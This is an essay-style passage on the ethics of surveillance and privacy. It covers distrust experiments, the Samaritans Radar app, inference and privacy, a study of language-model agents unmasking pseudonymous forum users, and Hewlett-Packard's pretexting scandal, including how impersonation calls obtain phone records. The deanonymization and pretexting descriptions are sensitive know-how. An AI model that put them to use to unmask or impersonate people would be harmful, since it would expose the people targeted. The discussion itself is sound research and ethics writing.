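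Some philosophers think that the woman's belief wronged Franklin, quite apart from what she did. They call this doxastic wronging, which means wronging someone by what you believe about them. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, who devised the case of Maria and the spilled wine, take this view, while David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that there is any such wrong. DiDomenico, in *The Epistemic Insignificance of Doxastic Wronging*, places the mistake before the belief. Suppose the woman had only wondered whether Franklin was an attendant, then walked over to ask if he was taking coats. If racial profiling prompted her to wonder, DiDomenico finds it plausible that she would have wronged him just as she did by believing it.

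DiDomenico supports this with an example of two diners who want more water. Kyle sees a young black woman standing in the corner and, based on her race and what he knows about who does service work, concludes that she is a waitress. Monique sees a young black woman come out of the kitchen in an apron, carrying two carafes, and concludes the same. Only Kyle seems to have done anything wrong, because of how he reached his conclusion. DiDomenico adds that people cannot choose their beliefs at will but have some control over the questions they ask and the possibilities they consider.

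Many people who check up on someone have not made up their minds. A store detective who follows a black customer may sincerely say that he has no view about whether she is stealing and is only trying to find out. On DiDomenico's view, he has still gone wrong by opening the inquiry for the reason he did. If the wrong lay entirely in belief, he would have done nothing wrong until he reached a conclusion, and perhaps nothing wrong at all if he concluded that she was honest.

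It also limits how much the right to a sufficient inquiry, from *Do Your Homework!*, can help the customer. DiDomenico points out that collecting more evidence would not have made the woman at the club less prone to racial profiling. Likewise, the detective cannot make up for a baseless suspicion by investigating it thoroughly, and the customer would probably prefer a less thorough investigation.

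DiDomenico claims that the error *always* comes before the belief, which seems too strong. Maria had good reason to wonder whether her partner had been drinking, because he smelled of wine. If she wronged him, it was by concluding too soon that he had. DiDomenico could reply that she first failed to consider whether someone had spilled wine on him. These descriptions are so similar that choosing between them matters little. For anyone deciding whether to check, the more useful lesson is that a suspicion needs a basis in the suspected person's own conduct or circumstances. A passing thought that someone dismisses at once may be a fault in the thinker, but it doesn't seem to injure Franklin much. Asking him directly is different, because he then has to answer.

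### Experiments on distrust

Economists have tried to measure how people react when somebody declines to trust them. Falk and Kosfeld (2004), in *Distrust*, paired students in Zurich anonymously for a single game. One played the agent, who does the work, and the other played the principal, who profits from it. The agent began with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received two for each. If the agent gave up 40 points, both finished with 80.

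Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the agent free to give nothing. In the first version Falk and Kosfeld reported, the minimum was 10, which guaranteed the principal 20 points. They also ran versions with minimums of 5 and 20, and each version had between 134 and 144 participants. A selfish agent gives as little as the rules allow, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. The agents stated in advance what they would give in either case, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to control and to freedom.

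*The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) reports an experiment in which principals could either require agents to give a minimum amount or leave them free to choose. Most agents gave less under control when the minimum was 5 or 10, and principals who imposed it earned less as a result. With a minimum of 10, agents gave on average about 31 percent more when left free. With a minimum of 20, the difference in giving was no longer statistically significant, because the higher minimum roughly offset the reduction caused by control. Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since a clear majority left agents free when the minimum was 5 or 10, but only about half did when it was 20. Many of the agents who gave less under control reported that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

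Another 72 students played a version in which the researchers set the minimum of 10 and the principals decided nothing. Agents in this version gave more than agents whose principal had chosen the same minimum. Both groups of agents had the same options and payoffs, so agents appear to have minded the principal's decision more than the restriction.

Later experiments found smaller effects. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 three times, with 364 students in Jena and Trento. The same team (Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2011) then added a fourth repetition, bringing the total to 476 students. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh the principal's benefit from imposing a minimum.

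The students' questionnaire answers were much closer to the original results. They reported a clear loss of motivation when they imagined being controlled at work. The team also ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee however they played, and in this version the losses from control did outweigh the gains. One possible explanation is that agents lose no money by being generous when the points are worthless, so they have more goodwill to withdraw. Whatever the explanation, what people say they would do if distrusted is a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake.

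It is also unclear whether the agents were punishing distrust. In some of the games in Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, a third party decided whether to impose a minimum of 10. The third party received a flat $5, so it gained nothing from the agent's work. Agents gave about as much when the third party imposed the minimum as when the principal did, but they gave noticeably more when the principal chose to leave them free than when the third party did. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents reward trust rather than punish distrust. That would make the thermometer request look less like an injury and more like a missed kindness, but only if people's effort shows whether they have been wronged, and the worker could feel insulted yet work as hard as before.

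All of these experiments restrict what the agent can do, and none involves checking up on anyone. A principal who imposes a minimum rules out the least generous choices but learns nothing about the agent, much like a shopkeeper who locks the till. Monitoring, such as with a camera above the till, leaves people's choices open and reveals which ones they make. So the game is at best indirect evidence about monitoring.

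Falk and Kosfeld cite several psychological experiments in which people were often less motivated to do a task when another person or a video camera was watching them. Enzle and Anderson found in 1993 that motivation fell particularly sharply when people thought they were being watched in order to control them. A study of 116 executives at medium-sized Dutch firms found that closer monitoring sometimes went with shorter working hours, but the firms may have monitored some executives more closely because they worked less.

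David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, recalled that General Electric guarded its tool bins zealously when he worked there in the late 1930s, and that many employees responded by taking tools whenever they could. He kept the bins open at his own company. This is only an anecdote, and it doesn't show that nobody steals from an open bin. Ploner and colleagues cite a field study by Nagin and others in which a significant fraction of employees took advantage of reduced monitoring, but a fair number did not. An employer's check that catches the first group also falls on the second, who did nothing to deserve it.

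### Checks that apply to everyone

An employer can avoid much of the insult by checking everybody. An officer who X-rays every bag at an airport suspects no passenger in particular, and a manager who asks all absent staff for evidence is not calling any one of them a liar. An experienced colleague may supervise new recruits to an intelligence agency for months, even after careful vetting, but few would take it personally, because lives depend on the work and every recruit is supervised. The game in which the researchers set the minimum fits this pattern, since agents objected less to a limit that their own principal had not chosen.

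But checking everyone intrudes on more people. If warehouse guards search every bag at the end of a shift, they insult each worker less than if they had picked her out, but they see just as much of what is in her bag, and in everyone else's too. Random selection is often a better compromise. It leaves most people alone and singles nobody out for a reason, if the selection really is random and the guard doesn't choose whom to stop by looking at their faces.

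A general rule can also be aimed at one person. If the manager announces on the morning the worker calls in sick that everyone must now send a photograph of the thermometer, she will know he has her in mind. A rule can also insult a whole group, as when the warehouse staff must open their bags at the gate while the office staff leave by another door. Parents who put the same monitoring app on all their children's computers avoid accusing one child, though the children may notice that nobody monitors the parents. Someone who checks up on a spouse cannot appeal to a general rule, because the rule would apply to only one person.

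## Piecing together facts that are each public

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched a free web application called Samaritans Radar. Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up. An algorithm searched the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed for words that suggested distress, and emailed the subscriber a link to any tweet it flagged, with advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) presented this as a second chance to notice a worrying tweet. Nobody told the people whose tweets Radar scanned. A petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, put the number of monitored accounts at over 900,000 by the day after the launch.

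Samaritans said in its published answers to questions about the app that all the tweets were public and so "user privacy is not an issue" (quoted in Rumbold and Wilson, 2018, *Privacy Rights and Public Information*). Many Twitter users disagreed. By the charity's own account, people from the mental health community warned that users would start to censor themselves in a place where they had found support, and that bullies could subscribe as easily as friends. The charity suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it for good in March 2015.

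The British data protection regulator rejected the charity's defence of Radar, even though every tweet was public and a subscriber could have read the same ones by scrolling. In a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reprints, the regulator held that organisations must use even public information fairly. It doubted that people would expect their words to trigger an email from Samaritans, which carries more weight than a tweet. It also mentioned press figures suggesting that only 4 percent of the alerts were genuine.

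If those figures were right, most of the people Radar flagged could complain that they were suspected without basis, even if the suspicion was well meant. But greater accuracy would have done little to reassure Radar's critics. They objected to software working out how they were feeling and telling their followers, and justifying that objection requires a theory of privacy that covers public information.

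### Privacy as appropriate flow

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the best-known attempt to explain how piecing together public facts can violate privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy by breaking the norms of the setting in which people act. The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control, because social life requires information to flow.

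Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains what "appropriately" means. Social life divides into contexts, such as medicine, education and friendship, each with its own roles, activities, purposes and norms about information. A complete norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, for example in confidence, with consent, for money, or under a warrant.

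Suppose a family doctor tells a specialist, in confidence, about the depression of a patient they are both treating. Nobody would object. If the patient's hairdresser tells the specialist instead, the sender has changed and the conversation is gossip. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient has changed and the doctor has betrayed the patient. If the doctor describes a patient the specialist has never treated, the subject has changed and the doctor has betrayed that patient instead. If the doctor reports how the patient votes, the type of information has changed to one unrelated to her treatment. If the doctor sells the specialist the notes, only the transmission principle has changed, but most patients would be appalled. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* uses the similar example of a doctor who sells records to a marketing company, which changes both the recipient and the transmission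 principle.

The same method explains why people object to being recorded in places where anyone can see them. If ten shoppers glance into your trolley on ten different days, each recipient learns very little, but a company that records all ten trips learns a good deal. People can also usually see who is looking at them, a transmission principle that they rarely notice and that a street camera removes.

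Radar kept the subject and the recipient the same, since the alert went to someone who already followed the author. But it turned a remark about a bad night into a warning about the author's mental health, which is a different type of information. The sender also changed from the author to Samaritans, which sent the warning without the author's knowledge.

A practice that breaches norms in this way is not necessarily wrong. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but allows a new practice to displace them if it better serves the interests of the people affected, general moral and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, so medical confidentiality protects public health as well as the patients. Public health can also be a reason to go against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious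 disease to the authorities. Radar does badly on this test because people were using Twitter to find support, and those who expect their words to set off an alarm tend to stop talking.

The theory works less well when people disagree about which context they are in. Samaritans could have described Twitter as a public square, where people speak to be heard, while its critics described something closer to a support group. The five parameters don't determine which description is right, and Nissenbaum does not rank the values needed to settle a close case, such as one life saved against many conversations lost. Norms also change. If a dozen charities had run something like Radar for ten years, alerts might have become the established practice, and the presumption would then favour them. Nissenbaum admits that established norms may reflect only what suits the powerful, and hopes that comparing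 them carefully with the alternatives will expose this.

### Revealing more than one knows

Radar mostly picked out single tweets, but the charity's defence would apply equally to someone who combined hundreds of them. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison about how much a combination can reveal. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Later a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who hears both remarks knows that the man is a murderer, though neither remark alone reveals this.

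Rumbold and Wilson think people keep their right to privacy over facts they did not know others could infer. They are replying to Judith Thomson, who held that someone can waive the right through carelessness, for example by leaving a picture where visitors could hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson answer that people can only waive a right on purpose, just as a driver who carelessly leaves the keys in the car has not given the car away.

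Their main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her genome online under her own name to encourage people to donate their DNA to research. She does not realise that a geneticist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she has kept secret. A researcher named Brian spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that Brian violates her right, because he had good reason to think she wanted to keep the disorder private. He could have announced her eye colour without wronging her. They accept that other considerations can override the right, as when a detective pieces together a suspect's movements.

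Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. Under the Inference Principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of Mainz's cases, Jones tells his neighbour Tim the technical details of his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones had hoped to keep his politics to himself. But he chose to talk about the truck, and Tim had every right to use the data, so Mainz cannot see at what point Tim could have wronged Jones. Mainz draws on Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of goods that arises from a just one by just steps must itself be just.

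Mainz also argues that the rival view demands too much. If Tim already knew about the correlation and could not help drawing the conclusion, he would have some obligation to look away when Jones drove home. If he had all the evidence but could not yet put it together, he would have a reason not to take a course in logic. Rumbold and Wilson accept a milder version of this problem. They say Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right merely by trying to deduce her illness from stories she told him at a party.

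Mainz is persuasive about conclusions that people cannot help drawing. The argument from legitimate steps is weaker when someone sets out to discover what another person is hiding, as Jerry's neighbour would have done if he had followed Jerry to the hospital. Mainz concedes in a footnote that someone may obtain harmless facts illegitimately, by deception, if he knows that they reveal a secret and that the man he asks does not realise this. So the asker's purpose can make it illegitimate to collect facts that are harmless in themselves. Someone who gathers the same facts from web pages to uncover the secret has the same purpose, though he deceives nobody.

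Annabel's case is less decisive than it looks, because Brian goes to the newspapers. If he had noticed the disorder and said nothing, fewer people would be sure he had wronged her. It seems that nobody has to avoid noticing things, but there is a moral reason not to work to uncover what a person evidently wants to keep private. The man who compiled a file on a stranger from the train acted against that reason, even though every page he read was public.

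Nissenbaum also rejects the Inference Principle, but without relying on what people intend. The American retailer Target analysed its customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. Target was entitled to know what its customers had bought, but on Nissenbaum's view that does not entitle it to know about their pregnancies, because stricter norms govern that information. Nissenbaum suggests that these norms might also apply to the purchase records once everyone knows what the records reveal.

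Some people provide none of the facts that others use to draw conclusions about them. Facebook has built "shadow profiles" of people who never joined, using what their friends uploaded. Mainz replies that everyone guesses at people's politics from the company they keep, and that if Facebook did wrong, the fault lies in how it collected or used the information. That may be right about casual guesses, but the theory that people waive their rights by disclosing facts cannot explain why someone who disclosed nothing should have no complaint.

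These views also lead to different conclusions about Radar. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that detecting suicidal thoughts from tweets violates privacy, whereas tracking seasonal flu probably does not, because flu carries no stigma and people mention it freely. Yet someone who tweets that she cannot go on has hardly revealed her distress by accident. Their argument fits better when a person's scattered remarks about sleep and work together reveal something she had not noticed herself. On Mainz's Inference Principle, Radar's inferences violated nobody's privacy if Samaritans had obtained the tweets legitimately. But Mainz does not say what legitimate collection requires, which people also dispute when companies scrape websites. A critic who thinks the charity needed its users' consent can therefore accept the principle and still condemn Radar.

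### Predictions and glimpses

Tim knows only that Jones *probably* votes Republican, and it may seem that knowing a probability cannot invade anyone's privacy. Philosophers distinguish individual evidence, which comes from the particular person, from statistical evidence about people like that person. Many people think a court should not convict someone on statistics alone, however strong they are. Skopek uses a similar idea to argue that algorithmic predictions about health often don't reduce anyone's privacy.

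Lauritz Munch, who wrote with Mainz about the drunk and the X-ray device, disagrees with both. Mainz reports that Munch defends a "symmetry thesis", which holds that, as far as privacy goes, there is no good reason to treat looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device differently from inferring its contents statistically. The evidence from the two methods has to be about equally strong for the comparison to be fair. Suppose Tim could peep at Jones's ballot through a gap in a curtain, in light so poor that he would misread it 15 percent of the time, or could rely on a model that is wrong just as often. An employer who wanted to get rid of Republicans would find the two methods equally useful, and Jones has the same reason to fear both.

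Mainz answers that looking through a gap in the curtain is an illegitimate way to get information, while talking about trucks is not. This explains why most people mind the peeping more, but Jones may still have something to fear from the prediction. If privacy matters partly because of what others may do with what they learn, the strength of their evidence should count as well as its source.

On the symmetry thesis, improving Radar's algorithm would have answered the regulator's worry about false alarms but made the complaint about privacy more serious. If only 4 percent of its alerts were genuine, an alert was very weak evidence that anyone was in distress, and sending one was very different from reading a diary. Sending an alert from a nearly perfect Radar would be much closer to reading a diary.

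### How a few ordinary facts single someone out

Combining facts can also reveal whom they are about. Each fact narrows the search by some number of bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. The United States has about 340 million residents, or roughly 2^28.3, so it takes about 28.3 bits to identify one of them.

Sex provides about 1 bit of information. A birthday, one of 365 days, adds 8.5 bits. The year of birth adds about 6.3 bits, the same as if people were spread evenly over some 79 years. A postal area adds about 15 bits, since there are roughly 33,000 of them. The total is 30.8 bits, or about 1.9 billion combinations, which is more than five for every resident. If people were distributed among these combinations at random, the chance that nobody else shared yours would be about 83 percent.

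That is close to Latanya Sweeney's estimate, cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), that 87 percent of the American population is unique by postal code, date of birth and sex. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with figures from the 2000 census and got only about 63 percent. People are not evenly spread. A postal area with 50,000 residents has only about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date, so only about 42 percent of its residents would be unique even if their ages were evenly distributed. But someone who shares a combination with one or two neighbours is still easy to identify, because any further fact will probably distinguish them.

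Almost any fact can help identify someone if the other facts don't already imply it. Lermen and colleagues note that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records, and that researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers using a handful of films. Some American judges reasoned similarly about combined movements in the location-tracking cases *Jones* and *Carpenter*. The file on the woman from the train included her employer, her running route and her sister's wedding, which would probably have been enough to find her even without her name.

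### Language models that put names to accounts

For years, people who wrote under a made-up name had some protection, because linking them to their real names took either structured data or hours of skilled work. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could make that link. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they already knew because the users' profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised what each user had written, added traits it inferred from their comments, and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user.

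The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly gave no answer in the rest, so its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent correctly named between 25 and 52 percent, with precision between 72 and 90 percent.

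These people were easier to find than most because they had not hidden who they were. A harder test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect their privacy. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent named 9 of 33 scientists and got 2 wrong. The team had refused on ethical grounds to unmask real pseudonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit, and it did not publish its prompts. But it did not give the scientists the same protection, and the study took away some of their anonymity.

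To work on a larger scale, the team also built a system that matches two sets of profiles. A model extracts revealing details from each person's posts, and the system converts them into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar people. Another model reasons about the nearest candidates and picks the likeliest, and the system returns a match only if its confidence score passes a threshold. With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, the system linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method. Without the reasoning step, it linked 4.4 percent. Matching people across film discussion groups on Reddit was much harder, and the system linked only 2.8 percent.

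Most of these tests assumed that everyone the system looked for was on the list of candidates. When many are missing, precision falls, because any name the system gives for a missing person is wrong. These errors can harm people who wrote none of the posts. Someone wrongly linked to an account about drug use may lose a job, even though the link reveals no secret of theirs.

### Whether cheapness matters

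Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is the cost. The woman from the train has the same complaint whether the man spent an evening on his file or had an agent produce it in two minutes, so this change may seem to make no moral difference.

That is true of a single file, but the time and money needed to compile one used to limit how many people did it. This never reliably stopped stalkers, who will put in the time, but it did stop many people with weak reasons, such as a landlord with a passing doubt or someone mildly curious about a colleague. When compiling a file costs a few dollars, they may all do it, and the people they look up are wronged just as much, for much less benefit.

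The low price of unmasking people also makes them less secure before anyone has looked them up. Bowen argued that rights protect people against what could easily happen as well as what does. A pseudonymous writer whom anyone could identify for a few dollars is worse off than one whom only a determined detective could find, even if nobody ever tries. It is harder to say who has wronged her. Someone who never looks her up has not, but someone who releases a tool for unmasking people may have wronged her. That is a reason to withhold such a tool, as the researchers did with theirs.

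If everyone soon knows what software can infer, Rumbold and Wilson's argument will be weaker in future cases, because fewer people could say that they had no idea what they were revealing. Mainz says that many people who share personal information online now know that others use it to draw inferences. One might conclude that anyone who keeps posting has accepted the risk, but people can know about a risk without agreeing to let others exploit it. A great deal of what is online also dates from before the tools existed. A woman who wrote about her divorce under a made-up name in 2012 could reasonably assume that nobody would take the trouble to identify her, and she didn't give her permission just because identifying her has since become easy.

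## Getting information by deception

Pretexting means obtaining information by pretending to be someone else or to have a different purpose. For example, someone's phone bill is not usually on the open web, and the phone company will normally release it only to the customer, so an outsider who wants it may pretend to be the customer.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whom a man called in January. He first collects the details the phone company uses to recognise the man, such as his address and part of his Social Security number, which American firms often use to check identity. Then he rings customer service, pretends to be the man and says he has lost his bill. If his answers to a few questions match the file, the clerk reads out the calls or sends a copy to an address the investigator supplies. If the clerk hesitates, the investigator can hang up and try another clerk.

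Impersonating a customer by phone works because the clerk's questions test the caller's knowledge rather than his identity. A date of birth and a postal code can help single someone out in a database, and they may also be what the clerk asks for. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that private investigators considered the phone companies' protection of customer records practically non-existent. An AI agent that answers a company's calls has the same difficulty verifying who is calling.

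### The clerk and the customer

The caller wrongs two people, in different ways. The clerk wants to help a customer and keep to the company's rules, and the caller uses these good intentions to get her to do something she would refuse if she knew the truth. She may also take the blame. In January 2006 Anthony Gentilucci, a security manager at the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP), explained in an e-mail to a colleague how a contractor was getting phone records by a ruse. He added that the operator shouldn't give them out "and that person is liable". *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the record of a hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, includes the e-mail. Gentilucci thought the method was "on the edge but above board", but the clerk's liability is surely a reason against it.

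The caller lies to the clerk, not to the customer. The customer's complaint is that a stranger has his phone records based on permission he never gave. In terms of Nissenbaum's theory, the caller misstates who the recipient is, so the clerk mistakes a breach for an ordinary flow of information. Because the customer doesn't know about it, he can't object or warn the people he called, whose numbers the stranger now has too.

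Getting information by deception can wrong both the person deceived and the person the information is about, but either wrong can occur without the other. A son who poses as his elderly father on the phone, with the father's permission, deceives the clerk but doesn't violate his father's privacy. If a clerk knowingly sells the father's records to a data broker, nobody has deceived the clerk, but the father has as strong a complaint as if someone had.

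### The Hewlett-Packard investigation

By early 2005, someone on HP's board was telling reporters about its confidential discussions. Larry Sonsini, an outside lawyer, asked each director about the leaks, and none admitted responsibility. George Keyworth was among those who denied it.

Patricia Dunn became the board's non-executive chairman soon afterwards. She testified that seven of the nine directors asked her individually to deal with the leaks, though the board never voted on it. A first investigation failed in 2005. New leaks in January 2006 involved another listed company and may have moved its share price by as much as 8 percent. Dunn and the chief executive, Mark Hurd, agreed to a second investigation. Kevin Hunsaker, the lawyer responsible for ethics investigations at HP, ran it under the general counsel, Ann Baskins.

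According to Internet News' *Feds Charge HP Investigator*, HP's staff relied on a contractor, Ronald DeLia, for the pretext calls. DeLia turned to a firm called Action Research Group, which hired Bryan Wagner to do the legwork. In February 2006 Wagner sent the firm call records for Keyworth's wife and for the couple's home phone and fax machine. Another contractor supplied records of a month of calls by Dawn Kawamoto, a reporter at the technology news site CNET. Dunn was also a target. Hurd later apologised to nine journalists, seven current or former directors and two employees, as well as to relatives of the journalists and directors.

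The investigators also invented an HP insider called Jacob and wrote to Kawamoto in his name from an untraceable e-mail account. They attached a document containing a hidden tracer and hoped that she would forward it to her source. The tracer would then report the internet address of whoever opened the document. The plan failed, and Fred Adler, the HP investigator who suggested the tracer, testified that at best it would have pointed to an AOL customer somewhere in northern California. Dunn called the plan "very clever" in an e-mail, which she told Congress she regretted. Hurd approved the false content but said that he did not remember hearing about a tracer.

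Some of HP's own staff objected while the investigation was still under way. On 7 February Vincent Nye, an investigator who worked with Adler on the case, wrote that the way they were getting phone records was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal". Adler complained to his manager too. They were assured that lawyers had approved the method. Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, said that the only legal opinion his committee had found came from DeLia's own lawyer, and that a law clerk had written it.

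At a meeting in May 2006, the board learned that the investigation had identified Keyworth as the source. According to Dunn, he later admitted to seven of ten leaks. Keyworth refused to resign at the meeting, but another director, Thomas Perkins, resigned on the spot. When the methods became public in September, Dunn at first planned to stay on as chairman until January, but JURIST's *HP braces for ‘pretexting’ hearing after board chair resigns* (2006) reported that she was leaving immediately. According to Gordon's *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal* (2006), two other directors and at least three senior executives also lost their positions over the scandal.

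Baskins resigned on the morning of the hearing, 28 September, and then refused to testify, as did everyone else on the first panel. Dunn did testify. She said she had believed that phone records were publicly available, and had not understood until that summer that the investigators were impersonating people. DeLia, however, had told Sonsini's firm that he had no doubt he had discussed impersonation with her. Whoever was right, several people at HP seem to have preferred not to know much. Hunsaker replied "I shouldn't have asked" when Gentilucci explained the ruse to him.

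California charged Dunn, Hunsaker, DeLia, Wagner and Matthew Depante of Action Research Group with crimes including identity theft and conspiracy. A judge dismissed the case against Dunn in March 2007, and HITB's *HP Spying Scandal Ends With a Whimper* reports that prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against HP's executives. Wagner pleaded guilty to federal charges, admitting he took part in a conspiracy that used Social Security numbers fraudulently, according to SC Media's *HP private eye pleads guilty to ID theft, conspiracy charges*. In July 2012 Matthew and Joseph Depante received three years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner, Employee And Contractor Of Private Investigative Firm Sentenced* (2012). Wagner, who was at the bottom of the chain and had least to gain from knowing who the source was, was the only person who went to prison; a court sentenced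 him to three months that December.

HP itself settled with California for $14.5 million in December 2006. Of this, $13.5 million went to a fund for investigating and prosecuting privacy crimes, $650,000 was a civil penalty and $350,000 covered the state's costs, according to CRN's *HP Settles California 'Pretexting' Charges, Pays $14.5 Million*. None of the settlement went to the people whose records the callers had taken. HP also accepted five years of stricter oversight of its investigations.

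### What the board was entitled to learn

Directors owe each other confidentiality, and shareholders can lose money when a director leaks board discussions, so HP's board was entitled to ask whether one of its members had talked to the press. But it had no such claim on Keyworth's wife or on Kawamoto, who had promised HP nothing. The phone records also couldn't fully answer the board's question, because a call log shows that two people spoke but not what they said. It also lists every other call, including calls to doctors and friends.

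HP had some lawful ways to investigate. Its employees agree that the company may search their work computers, e-mail and office phone records, and the investigators did go through HP's own phone records. For private records, the obvious step was to ask the directors for them. At the hearing Joe Barton, who chaired the full committee, asked Dunn for hers, and she said she would give them to him. Barton replied that he wouldn't give her his. He would have to sign a subpoena to get hers without her consent, and he thought that was how it should be.

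A director might well have refused, but the board could then have decided how to interpret the refusal. If the leaks broke securities law, as Dunn thought possible, HP could have gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can compel evidence. It could also have given each director papers with slightly different wording, so that a quotation in the press would identify the source. This is also a trick, but it affects only people who have agreed to keep the papers confidential.

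Dunn said the investigators had advised her that an investigation is no longer valid once its subjects know all the details of how it works. This is a good reason for secrecy when investigators are waiting to see what somebody will do next, but a poor one when they want old phone records, which no director could have altered. An open demand for the records might have frightened the source into silence, but stopping the leaks was a large part of what the board wanted.

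### What the law forbids

The federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 already banned pretexting for bank records. *Pretexting Ban a Federal Done Deal* (Mark, 2007) describes phone records as a legal grey area by comparison, though the law was clearer than HP's defenders suggested. At the hearing, Whitfield read out a Californian statute that prohibited using false pretences to get customer records from a utility, and Sonsini agreed that it might well apply. Adler had also told Hunsaker in January 2006 that HP could not legally get such records unless it paid the bill or had consent.

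The House had passed a bill against phone pretexting in April 2006, and the Senate passed it on 8 December, the day after HP settled. *Bush Signs* credits the scandal with helping to revive the effort after it lost momentum. The U.S. Congress' *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006* (2007) makes it a crime to obtain, or try to obtain, confidential phone records by lying to a phone company's employee or customer, supplying a false document, or opening a customer's online account without permission. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, with up to five more in aggravated cases, such as when the offender targets more than 50 customers in a year or knows that somebody may use the records for stalking.

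The Act also covers people who buy or receive the records without the customer's authorisation, or who have reason to know that somebody obtained them by fraud. A company at the top of a chain like HP's can no longer defend itself by saying that someone else made the calls. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies. It protects only phone records, so posing as a patient to get a medical file doesn't violate it, though it may break other laws.

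### Testers who pose as tenants

Deception does not seem to taint every inquiry. Civil rights groups in the United States have long used it to expose housing discrimination, and few people think they should stop. In a paired test, a black tester and a white tester with similar incomes and households ask a letting agent about the same flat, though neither wants to rent it. If the agent tells only the white tester that it is available, the group has evidence it could hardly have got by asking her whether she discriminates. Somebody could have taken the flat between the two visits, so one test may prove little, and groups often repeat it.

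The US Supreme Court considered the use of housing testers in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a black tester, said a Virginia company had repeatedly told her it had no vacancies while telling a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act forbids lying to any person, because of race, about whether a home is available. The Court held that Coleman could sue over the lie even if she had expected it and never intended to rent. The white tester had no such claim, because the company had told him the truth. So a tester who deceives an agent about her purpose can still be wronged if the agent lies to her.

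Testing differs from HP's phone calls partly in what it reveals. A tester learns how an agent treats a member of the public who asks about a flat. The agent has no right to keep that secret from the people she deals with. If the tester used the visit to read the agent's diary, the good cause would not excuse it. It also matters that the person deceived is the one the tester learns about. Suppose the same group suspected a landlord of charging black tenants higher deposits, and rang his bank posing as those tenants to get their payment records. Its purpose would be just as good, but it would expose the finances of the people it meant to help.

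Testing also has to be secret, because an agent who knew which caller was the tester would treat that caller well. A need for secrecy can't justify a deception by itself, since burglars need secrecy too, but it is a necessary condition that many lies don't meet. For example, someone who pretends to be a prospective tenant just to find out whether a building allows dogs could get the answer by asking openly.

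The philosopher Sissela Bok suggested another way to judge deceptive practices: whether people could openly debate them and agree to them in advance, as they might agree to unmarked police cars. Testing does well by this standard, because a city can announce that testers will visit its letting agents without saying when, and the warning may improve how agents behave. The standard counts against HP's deception, because the company could hardly have announced that it might ring its directors' phone companies and impersonate the directors.

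An honest agent may still resent losing an afternoon to someone who never wanted the flat. She has done nothing to deserve the lie, and most of the reasons for testing concern other agents. This moral cost is real but small, and groups that run tests can reduce it by keeping visits short and publishing nothing about agents who treat both testers alike. Undercover reporters need a stronger justification because they may deceive people for months.

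One of HP's own practices was closer to testing. Dunn told the hearing that the company's investigators sometimes posed as customers to catch unauthorised dealers in its products. A dealer who is fooled this way reveals only information about himself, namely what he is willing to sell to a stranger. Jacob also posed as someone he was not, but he did so to make a reporter unknowingly betray a source.

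## Taking data from websites: requests, contracts and computer-crime law

So much information about people is on the web that an investigator can often collect it without calling or lying to anyone. Scraping means using a program to load web pages and copy their contents, usually thousands at a time. Website owners often object, in ways that range from a polite request to a locked page, and courts have spent years deciding which of these objections a scraper may legally ignore. But the information is rarely about the website's owner, so whether the owner permits scraping does not determine whether it wrongs the people described on the pages.

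### Five ways a website can refuse

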